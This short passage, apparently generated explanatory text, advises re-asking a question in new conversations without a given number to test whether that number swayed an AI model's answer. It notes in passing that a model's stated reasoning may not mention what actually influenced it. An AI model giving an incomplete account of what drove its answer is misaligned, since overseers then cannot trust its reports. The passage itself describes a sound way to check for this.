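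A safer way to find out whether a number affected a particular answer is to ask the question again in a new conversation without the number, several times if the answers vary. A clear difference would show that the number affected the answer, whether or not the reasoning mentioned it.
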